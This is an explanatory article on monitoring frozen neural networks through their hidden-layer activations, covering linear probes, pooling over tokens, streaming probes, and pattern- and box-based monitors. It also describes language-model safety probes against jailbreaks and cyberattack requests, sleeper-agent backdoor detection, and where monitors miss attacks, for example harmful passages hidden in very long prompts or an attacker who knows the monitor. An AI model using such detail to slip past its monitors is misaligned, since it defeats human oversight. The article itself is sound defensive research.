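# Monitoring a Frozen Neural Network by Reading Its Intermediate Layers

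## What it means to monitor a network from its hidden layers

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using many examples. Neural networks detect pedestrians in camera images, help drones find a safe place to land, and answer questions as chatbots. They also make mistakes, often with no outward sign, and testing before release cannot cover every situation. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, separate components that check a network while it runs and warn when an answer looks unreliable or a request looks harmful.

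Some of these monitors read the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output. The monitored network, called the base network here, stays exactly as its developers trained it. The monitor is usually much smaller and works from a copy of those values. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how much reading the intermediate values improves monitoring, what resources the monitor takes to build and run, and how engineers of safety-critical systems benefit from leaving the base network unchanged.

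### Layers, activations and frozen weights

ResNet-50, an image classifier that researchers often use as a test case, assigns a colour photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The photograph arrives as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total. The network processes these numbers in stages called layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the shapes of these outputs. They go from a 28 by 28 grid with 256 values at each position early in the network to a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position near the end. A final layer turns these values into one score per category, and the network picks the category with the highest score.

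A network's activations are the values it computes for a given input, and its hidden layers are the layers between input and output. In the basic design that Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) describe in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, a unit called a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it. A common choice of function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has the weights 0.5 and −3 and receives the inputs 2 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −2, so the activation is 0. If the second input were 0, the sum and the activation would both be 1.

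A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A new photograph changes the activations but not the weights. In a frozen network, the weights also stay the same while engineers build and use the monitor.

Language models work on the same principle, but the amount of data their monitors receive varies with the length of the input, whereas an image classifier with a fixed input size always produces the same amount. A language model receives text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and every layer produces one activation vector per token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) monitor Google's language model by collecting these vectors from a single layer in the middle of the model. A prompt of n tokens then yields n vectors of d values each, where d depends on the model's design. If d were 4,000, a ten-token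 question would yield 40,000 numbers and a 100,000-token document would yield 400 million. The monitor therefore needs a way to reduce many vectors to one vector or score, a step known as pooling.

### The base network in two halves

A simple notation helps to keep the base network and the monitor apart. Choose a hidden layer and cut the network there. Let Φ stand for everything up to the cut and Ψ for everything after it. For an input x, the network computes

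z = Φ(x), and then y = Ψ(z),

where z is the set of activations at the cut and y is the output. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) use this division in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey of monitors for cars and robots. The monitor is a further function, m, which takes a copy of z and returns a score m(z). If the score exceeds a chosen threshold τ, the monitor raises a warning.

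In ResNet-50, a cut after the thirteenth of its sixteen main blocks gives a z of 14 × 14 × 1,024 values, about 200,000 in all. Ψ then consists of the last three blocks and the final classifier. The tap is the point where the copy leaves the network. Moving the tap changes which layers belong to Φ and which to Ψ, but the network stays the same and its output is still Ψ(Φ(x)), with or without a monitor.

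The base network has to compute Φ(x) anyway, so the only additional computation is m, as Kramár and colleagues point out. The monitor m also has its own weights, so engineers can retrain or remove it without changing Φ or Ψ. However, copying z and computing m take time and memory on real hardware, which the equations leave out, so y may arrive later even though its formula is unchanged.

The notation does not make m correct. In most software, a runtime check can compare the system's state with a rule, but a perception network has no comparable check because nobody supplies the photograph's true label during operation. Every monitor of such a network must therefore rely on indirect evidence of error, as Cheng and colleagues' 2023 tutorial explains.

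### Input, hidden layers or output

A monitor can take that evidence from x, from z or from y, and researchers commonly classify monitors on this basis.

Input monitors examine the input x before or while the base network processes it. Some use classical image processing, for example to find water drops on a camera lens. Others use an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images; an image it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. These monitors have the advantage of being independent of the base network, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) also identifies this independence as their main drawback. Two networks trained on the same photographs can fail on different photographs, but a monitor that reads only the photograph must give the same result for both networks.

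Output monitors are the simplest to install. For a classifier, they need only the final scores, which a function called softmax usually converts into positive numbers that add up to 1. A monitor can treat these numbers as probabilities and distrust any answer with a low one, but it will miss some inputs that make no sense to the network, because the network can still be highly confident about them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1. As a partial remedy, dividing the scores by 3 before applying softmax and rejecting any answer below 0.6 removed much of the clothing while keeping performance on real digits.

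A language model's output is text, and the monitor is often a second language model that reads it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, describe this as common practice for AI agents, where the second model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. A text monitor can be used with many base models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts it with an activation monitor, which is tied to one version of one model but has access to internal states that the text does not show.

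Monitors of hidden layers work from z, which depends on both the input and the weights of this particular network. They can therefore respond to an input that this network handles badly even if another network would handle it well. But nobody can say in advance which layer to read. Ferreira and colleagues found that different layers and methods did best on different datasets, with no agreed guidelines for choosing among them.

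Schotschneider and colleagues write that monitors of internal activations often need a lot of computation, whereas Kramár and colleagues present them as the option that needs less. Much of this disagreement probably arises because they compare the monitors with different alternatives. Reading 200,000 activations takes more computation than reading 1,000 output scores, but far less than running a second language model.

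Ferreira and colleagues use "internal" only for mechanisms that developers train into the base network, such as a built-in option to refuse an answer. They call a separate monitor "external" even if it reads the network's hidden layers.

### How to tell a good monitor from a bad one

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. The two usually rise and fall together. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) tested a monitor that warned whenever the on-off pattern of neurons in one layer differed too much from the patterns seen in training. The network they monitored misread 1.19% of handwritten digits, or 119 in every 10,000. The table converts their percentages into counts and rates for three settings of the monitor.

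| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged per 10,000 | Misread images among them | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Even at the most tolerant setting, 41 of the 60 warnings were false alarms. Errors are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate on the 9,881 good cases can produce more warnings than a high detection rate on the 119 bad ones. The problem is worse for public chatbots, where harmful requests make up a tiny part of the traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes safeguards for the company's Claude models, reports that the newer system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, or 500 in a million. The older system had added refusals on 0.38%, or 3,800 in a million.

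These rates depend on the threshold, so researchers also use a measure that does not, usually AUROC. It is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose three bad cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good cases score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

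A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. AUROC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%, so nine-tenths of its range is above 10%, where few operators could tolerate the false alarms. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used a version that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%.

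All of these figures also depend on what counts as a bad case. Many studies ask a monitor to detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the base network's training data. Examples are a dog on the road, if the training categories did not include animals, and fog, if the training images all showed clear weather. But an unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. If the network classifies 90 of 100 foggy photographs correctly, a monitor that flags all 100 detects fog perfectly but raises 90 false alarms as a detector of errors. Familiar inputs can also produce errors, as the misread digits show. For these reasons, Ferreira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch wrong predictions, which seems the better standard wherever the purpose is safety.

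### From research instrument to safeguard

The small classifiers now used on language models began as a way to study networks. In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on the activations of each main block of ResNet-50 to predict the category of a photograph. The error rate fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 51% after the thirteenth block and 31% after the last. They compared probes to thermometers and made sure that training a probe sent no signal back into the network.

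They wanted to understand and debug networks. In one experiment, probes showed that half of a very deep network contributed nothing, even though training seemed to be succeeding. They also noted that a probe could predict labels other than the network's own categories. A monitor needs this ability because its label is something like "this answer is wrong" or "this request is harmful".

Cheng and colleagues' 2018 monitor, designed with automated driving in mind, read activations while the network was in operation. In their illustration, a network classifies a scooter as a car, but the activations match none of the patterns produced by cars in training, so the monitor reports the decision as doubtful. The monitor compared each new pattern with a stored record instead of using a trained probe.

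Some years later, researchers began considering probes as safeguards for language models. In 2024 Anthropic applied them to "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. A simple linear detector on the middle layers was good at identifying which prompts would set off the bad behaviour. Anthropic left open whether deception that arose without deliberate training would be as easy to detect. The following year Cunningham and colleagues tested probes against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

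By 2026, probes were running on live traffic. Kramár and colleagues report the use of probes in public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. At Anthropic, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones on for closer examination. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes a growing reliance on probes to protect AI agents from malicious instructions. AI companies also use probes to monitor their models internally. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring system, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

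## How a trained classifier reads a hidden layer

The simplest trained monitor is a linear classifier that takes the activations z at one tap and returns a score between 0 and 1. To build one, engineers choose the tap, run labelled examples through the frozen base network, save the activations, fit the classifier to them, and pick a threshold using examples the classifier has not seen. The monitor runs alongside the base network. Fitting the classifier is easy, but good labels are harder to get. For language models, engineers must also combine the activations of many tokens into one score.

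### Collecting labelled activations

Engineers choose which layer to read by convention or by trial. Kramár and colleagues followed convention in reading the middle layer of Gemini. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They repeatedly trained a probe on four-fifths of their examples and tested it on the remaining fifth, and chose layer 31 of 80.

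Each training example needs a label y, which is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one. If the monitor is meant to catch an image classifier's mistakes, engineers can run the classifier on photographs whose categories they know and set y to 1 for each one it gets wrong. But an accurate classifier produces few mistakes to train on. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) used a digit classifier that was 99.65% accurate, so it made only about 35 errors per 10,000 images. To get more errors, they pasted small black squares onto test images and kept the images that the network then misread.

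Examples of misuse are also scarce, so developers often have a language model write them. In their 2025 work on low-compute classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. Claude models wrote all the prompts from a list of permitted and forbidden content. The researchers then converted some of them into other languages, ciphers and known jailbreak formats.

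A probe trained on synthetic examples can learn the wrong pattern. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a poor answer could do serious harm, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write examples. The first batches relied too much on telltale words, so the team trained a simple word-counting classifier and deleted the examples it classified most easily. This did not fully solve the problem, and their summary of the work includes a false alarm from the finished probe on a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. Adding 32 real labelled examples from the intended setting raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97.

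After the examples are labeled, engineers run each one through the base network once and copy z at the tap. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving these values to disk, which let them try many probe designs without running Gemini again, on machines far too small to hold it. This works well for one layer, but the files grow with every layer added. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose probe reads all the layers of a Claude model, recommends recomputing the activations during training instead.

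### Fitting the classifier

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·z + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

The vector w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ (the sigmoid function) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if z has only two values, 1 and 0.5, and the probe currently has w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, then the raw score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and p = σ(1), or about 0.73.

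Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, which measures how far p is from the label. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p).

If the example is a bad case (y = 1), the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If it is a good case, the loss is about 1.31, because the probe gave the correct label a probability of only 0.27. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is (p − y)z for w and p − y for b. For a bad case, p − y is −0.27, so subtracting the gradient moves w to about (2.27, −0.87) and b to −0.23. This raises p for the same example to 0.83. Training repeats this process over all the examples, usually with smaller steps.

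The loss also has a gradient with respect to z, namely (p − y)w, and z depends on the weights of Φ, the part of the base network before the tap. Ordinary training software would backpropagate through z and adjust those weights too. Alain and Bengio describe two ways to prevent this. One is a stop-gradient operation, which makes the software treat z as a constant, so the gradient for every weight in Φ is zero. The other is to manage the probe's parameters separately, so the training procedure updates only w and b. This separation is obvious when the probe is trained on saved activations, because the saved numbers have no link back to the weights that produced them.

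Alain and Bengio also point out that fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Probes with extra layers lose this guarantee, and their quality varies with their random starting weights. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs 100 times and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This reduced their weighted test error by only 0.008 on average compared with a typical run. The choice of design mattered much more, with typical errors ranging from 0.064 for a plain linear probe to 0.025 for the best alternative.

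### Setting the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is rarely a good default, because good cases vastly outnumber bad ones in real traffic, and false alarms and missed attacks do different amounts of harm. Engineers set the threshold τ using examples held out from fitting the classifier.

One way to set the threshold τ is to fix the false positive rate in advance. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers at thresholds that would lead to refusing 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. With 10,000 conversations, τ would be just below the tenth-highest score.

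Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. They give false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. For simplicity, consider only the first two kinds of error. A threshold that flags 0.5% of ordinary traffic and misses 10% of attacks has a weighted error of (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10) / 55, or 1.4%. A looser threshold that flags 2% and misses 4% has a weighted error of 2.2%. This method therefore selects the stricter threshold, even though it misses more than twice as many attacks. Choosing the weights is as much a policy decision as a technical one. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of 1, but the team changed this weight because the resulting thresholds missed too many attacks.

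### What "no extra preprocessing" means

Before a neural network processes an input, software resizes a photograph and rescales its pixel values, or splits a text into tokens and converts each token into numbers. The network's early layers then extract features such as edges, shapes or the meaning of a word in its context. A separate monitoring network would have to repeat all of this, whereas a probe uses the results the base network has already computed. In this sense the probe needs no extra preprocessing, though it still has several requirements of its own.

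Labels are the most obvious, though engineers need them only for training and testing. The activations may also need scaling, because some typically range over hundreds while others stay near zero, which can slow or distort the fitting. A common remedy is to subtract each activation's training average μ and divide by its typical spread s. For a linear probe this step costs nothing once training ends, since

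w·((z − μ)/s) + b = (w/s)·z + (b − w·(μ/s)).

Engineers can therefore build the scaling into the probe's weights and constant, and feed the probe unscaled activations. More complicated probes may have to rescale the activations every time. For example, a probe that Google's automated search program AlphaEvolve designed for Kramár and colleagues begins with a normalisation step.

Alain and Bengio found that early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produced a few million values, so a single probe could take up gigabytes of storage. To shrink the input, they suggest using a fixed random subset of the values, projecting them to a smaller space, or pooling over image positions, which is the method they chose for ResNet-50. Averaging over the 14 by 14 grid described earlier leaves 1,024 values instead of about 200,000, but discards where in the picture each feature appeared. A probe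 on the averaged activations could detect that an image contains something odd but might not be able to locate it.

The monitor must also match each set of activations to the right request. Servers commonly process several requests together and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens. If an average includes filler tokens, or a score is attached to a neighbouring request, the warnings will be wrong even though the probe's formula is correct. Some tokens within a request may not belong in the score either. When testing for truthfulness, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) pools only over the answer and excludes the question and any special formatting tokens.

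A monitor can read the base network's activations without extra computation by that network only if it uses the input exactly as the network received it. McKenzie and colleagues state that their compute estimates assume this. Asking the same language model "is this conversation high-stakes?" in a new prompt requires processing the whole conversation again. The "suffix probe" that Cunningham and colleagues tested in 2025 requires some additional computation by the base network, because it appends a question about biological weapons to the user's prompt and reads the activations at the end of that question.

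### Pooling over the tokens of a text

In a language model, a linear probe can give each token t a score s_t = w·z_t + b, where z_t is the token's activation vector. For a text of n tokens, the monitor then has to combine n scores into one. A simple option is to use only the score of the last token, whose activations can reflect all the earlier tokens. The table shows the main alternatives.

| Method | Combined score |
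|---|---|
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Exponential moving average, then maximum | the largest E_t, where E_t = α s_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1) and E_0 = 0 |
| Attention | the sum of a_t (v·z_t), where a_t = exp(q·z_t) / Σ_j exp(q·z_j) |
| MultiMax | for each of several vectors v_h, the largest v_h·z_t; then the sum of these |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest average of T neighbouring scores |

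The mean weights every token equally. For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation vector, so engineers can store one vector per text for training. The exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight. With α = 0.5, each token counts half as much as the one after it. Cunningham and colleagues, who introduced this version in 2025, train the probe on means and apply the moving average only when the monitor is in use.

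An attention probe learns two vectors. The first, q, determines each token's weight a_t, and the second, v, determines what the token contributes. The weights add up to 1. A softmax probe is simpler and uses one vector for both purposes. Kramár and colleagues use several pairs of vectors, called heads, and first pass each activation vector through a small two-layer network. Their MultiMax probe also has several heads, but each head uses only its highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average. They also compute an attention-weighted average over every rolling window of ten tokens and keep the largest average.

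To illustrate the effect of this choice, suppose that harmless tokens score −2, harmful tokens score 6, and the monitor warns if the combined score is above 0. A text of 1,000 tokens contains a passage of ten harmful tokens. With the mean, the combined score is (990 × −2 + 10 × 6) / 1,000 = −1.92, close to the −2 of an entirely harmless text, so the monitor does not warn. With the maximum, the combined score is 6, so the monitor warns. The table also includes a text of 100,000 tokens with the same passage, and a harmless text in which one technical word scores 6. In the attention row, q·z_t is 4 for tokens that score 6 and 0 for all others, and v·z_t is the token's score.

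| Method | Ten harmful tokens in 1,000 | Ten harmful tokens in 100,000 | One stray word in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.92 | −2.00 | −1.99 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5), then maximum | 5.99 | 5.99 | 2.00 |
| Attention | 0.84 | −1.96 | −1.59 |
| Maximum of rolling means (T = 10) | 6.00 | 6.00 | −1.20 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Attention detects the passage in the medium-length text but misses it in the very long one. Each harmful token gets about 55 times the weight of a harmless one, which is not enough against 99,990 harmless tokens. The maximum always detects the passage, but it also flags the stray word. Rolling means give the right result in all three cases here because the passage is as long as the window, but they could miss a much shorter passage.

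Kramár and colleagues similarly trained probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones, in which they had hidden requests for help with cyberattacks among large amounts of computer code. The ordinary long prompts used for comparison averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
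| Moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |

An attention probe can handle long prompts if its training includes them. One trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, about as good as the rolling windows. But the saved activations no longer fit in the training hardware's memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

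McKenzie and colleagues got almost the opposite ranking. Their best probes used attention, softmax weighting or the plain mean. Probes that used the maximum or a rolling mean did worse on most datasets, and those that used the last token did badly throughout. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its context, whereas the maximum reflects only the most alarming word. This seems reasonable, since a request for malware can take up one line of a long document, but a conversation about medication may be high-stakes only because of details scattered through it.

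No method was best overall in other comparisons either. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for the environmental topic and max pooling for the other two. Max pooling there means taking the largest value of each activation separately before classification, not taking the highest token score. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention did consistently worse than the mean. An attention probe has to learn both which tokens matter and what they mean, and it may have too few examples to do so if one of the two classes is rare.

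Probes can also perform worse when the pooling used in operation differs from the pooling used in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* fitted probes to the last token of each text and then applied them to every token, keeping the maximum score. This lowered AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. Kramár and colleagues saw a more drastic effect when they trained a probe with attention and then switched to MultiMax; the probe then flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. Their rolling-window probe, however, had about the same overall error with either method of pooling.

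### Scoring text while the model is writing it

A monitor that checks prompts can compute its score after the last token, but one that checks answers often has to update its score after every token, because users see the text as the model produces it and a warning at the end comes too late. Each update can use only the tokens produced so far.

Updating the score takes little computation for most kinds of pooling. A moving average requires storing only its previous value. Kramár and colleagues show that attention can also be updated without going back over earlier tokens, by storing two numbers for each head, the current average A and the sum Z of the exponential weights so far. When a token arrives with attention score u and value v, the monitor adds e^u to Z and then moves A towards v by the fraction e^u / Z. It can then discard the token's activations.

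Training is harder because the labels cover whole exchanges. An annotator or a language model can mark a conversation as harmful without marking the token at which the harm begins. *Constitutional Classifiers++* explains why giving every token the label of its exchange fails. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one goes on to a dangerous request and is labelled 1, while the other stays harmless and is labelled 0. For each token of the shared opening, the probe receives identical activations with opposite labels. If p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns to the token, the combined loss is −log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe towards uncertainty about harmless text.

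Their solution has two parts. The first is to smooth the scores by averaging the latest 16 of them:

s̄_t = (s_t + s_(t−1) + … + s_(t−15)) / 16.

One odd token now has only a sixteenth of its former influence, so a high score requires fairly consistent evidence. The second part is a weighted loss,

L = Σ_t ω_t · BCE(y, σ(s̄_t)), where ω_t = exp(s̄_t/T) / Σ_j exp(s̄_j/T).

BCE is the binary cross-entropy introduced earlier. The temperature T, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much more weight high scores get. Positions to which the probe gives low harm scores have almost no effect on the loss.

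Suppose a harmful exchange has 100 smoothed scores, the first 84 at −4 and the last 16 at 4, as a good probe should produce if the harm comes at the end. With equal weights, the average loss would be 3.38, nearly all of it a penalty for correctly treating the opening as harmless. With the new weights, it is 0.03. In a harmless exchange with 99 scores of −4 and one of 4, the single high score would trigger a false alarm. Equal weights would give a loss of only 0.06, while the new weights give 3.89. The new weights therefore make the training loss resemble how a streaming monitor works, where one high score is enough to stop an answer.

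In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful jailbreaks, and combining them worked best. In operation, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average so that they don't have to store the last 16 scores. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues uses similar weights, but to combine token scores into one score for a complete text.

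He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that the weighted loss lets a few high-scoring tokens dominate, so the probe reacts to sensitive terms even when experts use them for legitimate reasons. They instead train on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows. For harmless exchanges only, they add a penalty if the scores within the suspicious parts vary a lot. In their tests with biological, chemical and similar material, the method raised the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 36% relative to earlier streaming probes.

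The improvement was less clear in some individual comparisons. On chemical weapons questions with Llama 3.1, a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, but the new method's scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points between runs. The method reduces the influence of isolated words but does not eliminate it, because the eight windows can overlap and one extreme token belongs to 16 successive windows. He and colleagues report that long professional conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms.

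### Earlier classifiers on vision networks

Computer vision researchers had trained small classifiers on frozen networks some years before these streaming probes, and their experiments exposed problems that still apply. Aigrain and Detyniecki's Introspection-Net, which has three layers of 128 neurons, predicts whether the base network's answer is correct by reading its logits, the final scores that go into softmax. Softmax keeps only the differences between the scores, so logits of 12, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, −6 and −7, although the first set may come from a clear digit and the second from something that barely resembles one.

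When the digit classifier received pictures of clothing, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.937 for a monitor that used the highest softmax probability. Its advantage on ordinary mistakes was small, with 0.878 against 0.863 for the digit classifier and 0.698 against 0.676 for a second network that recognised objects in small colour photographs. The training data contained 700 examples of each kind of failure in the tests, so the near-perfect results show that the logits separate known kinds of failure, but not how the monitor would handle a new kind. Aigrain and Detyniecki name this need for examples of failure as one of the method's main drawbacks.

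Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, used a small classifier to help verify a network developed by Audi that takes camera images and suggests where a car should drive next. An engineer might want to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, but nobody can write down "the road bends to the right" as a condition on millions of pixels. The team therefore used labelled examples to train the classifier to recognise such images from the activations of neurons close to the output. A proof then only has to cover the last few layers and show that no allowed set of activations makes the classifier report a right-hand bend while the network suggests steering far left.

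The proof of this property depends on certain assumptions, including that activations on the road stay within limits derived from the training data. It also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier fails to recognise it, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ at best.

The classifier failed for some properties. When the team tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes from the same late layers, the result was close to chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to choose a path gradually discards information it does not need for that task. A probe can only use information still present in the layer it reads, and collecting more labels does not change that.

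In *Monitor your models with Total Activation Classifiers*, Monteiro, Rodríguez and colleagues focus mainly on security. They propose private "monitor modules" that read the internal states of a public model, so an attacker can study the model but not the monitor. The monitor can make its own prediction and flag any disagreement with the public model, or it can estimate how reliable the public model's answer is.

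In Monteiro and colleagues' version, each category has a fixed code of zeros and ones for every layer, chosen so that the codes differ as much as possible. Small trained components convert each layer's activations into a profile, which the monitor compares with the codes. A poor match with every code suggests that the image is unfamiliar or manipulated. Developers can train the base network together with these components or leave it frozen. In tests on small colour photographs, manipulated images matched the codes less closely than clean ones, even when the attacker knew the public model and the table of codes. However, the researchers acknowledge that an attacker with access to the monitor itself would defeat it, so the protection depends on keeping the monitor secret.

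## Monitors that compare activations with those seen in training

A trained classifier needs examples of failure, and it may not detect kinds of failure missing from those examples. Another family of monitors uses the base network's own training data. Engineers run this data through the frozen network again and record what the activations look like. The monitor then warns when a new input produces activations that don't fit this record. The basic designs need no examples of failure, although several later ones use some. The network may still answer correctly when its activations are unusual, so these monitors are useful only to the extent that unusual activations and wrong answers occur together.

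### On/off patterns

The 2018 monitor by Cheng and colleagues keeps one bit per neuron, 1 if the activation is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers build it in three steps:

1. Run all the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these images, note the pattern of ones and zeros in a layer near the output, and add it to a set for the image's category.
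3. Enlarge each set with every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions.

When the network assigns a new image to a category, the monitor warns if the image's pattern is not in that category's set. The set contains every pattern within Hamming distance γ of a stored pattern, meaning that the two differ in at most γ positions. Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern is 001. With γ = 1, the set contains 001, 101, 011 and 000. The pattern 111 differs from 001 in two positions, so it triggers a warning.

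In a layer of 40 neurons, every pattern has 820 others within a distance of 2, so a plain list would quickly get very long. Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about single neurons. A lookup takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. In practice, the diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons with the most influence on the category's score.

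Engineers choose γ by testing the monitor on labelled images that were not used to build it. In a test on German traffic signs, Cheng and colleagues monitored a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer, for stop signs only. With γ = 0, the monitor flagged 33% of images, and the network had misclassified 10% of those. With γ = 3, it flagged 4.6%, and the network had misclassified 55% of those.

### Boxes

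An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 throughout training, a value of 50 gets the same bit as a value of 0.3. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, therefore recorded the range of each neuron instead. For each category, their method works as follows:

1. Collect the activations at the chosen layer for all training images of that category that the network classifies correctly.
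2. Divide them into clusters of similar activations. This step is optional.
3. For each cluster, store the smallest and largest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box.

In operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new activations lie inside at least one box for the predicted category, and issues a warning otherwise.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, and three training images of one category produced the activations (0.2, 1.0), (0.5, 1.4) and (0.4, 0.8). The first neuron ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 and the second from 0.8 to 1.4, so without clustering the box is [0.2, 0.5] × [0.8, 1.4]. The network then assigns three new images to this category.

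| New activations | First neuron in range? | Second neuron in range? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 1.1) | yes | yes | accept |
| (0.9, 1.2) | no | yes | warn |
| (0.2, 1.4) | yes | yes | accept |

An on/off monitor would have accepted all three, because both neurons are positive every time. The box accepts the third point, (0.2, 1.4), which combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second, even though the nearest training point is 0.3 away. Yet it would warn about (0.52, 1.4), which is only 0.02 from a training point. This happens because the box checks each neuron separately and ignores which values occur together. More neurons make the problem worse. A box over 40 neurons has 2^40 corners, or about a trillion, so 60,000 training images must leave almost all of them empty.

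The monitor never warns about an image used to build its boxes, so a warning always means that the activations are new for that category. Cheng and colleagues make the same argument for on/off patterns and expect this certainty to make a monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. The absence of a warning does not guarantee a correct answer, because the network can also be wrong when its activations fall inside a box.

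Boxes were also easier to compute with. In the 2019 experiments, a box monitor on four layers checked 10,000 digit images in about 2 seconds, while an on/off monitor on one layer took 17 seconds. The on/off monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

### Making the boxes fit better

Clustering removes some of the empty space. In the example, the usual algorithm (k-means) would group (0.2, 1.0) with (0.4, 0.8) and leave (0.5, 1.4) by itself. The boxes are then [0.2, 0.4] × [0.8, 1.0] and a single point. The empty corner lies outside both, so the monitor warns about it, but it also warns about (0.45, 1.1), which the larger box accepted. Smaller boxes catch more unfamiliar inputs but need more training data to avoid false alarms. With fewer than 1,000 training images per category of traffic sign, Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

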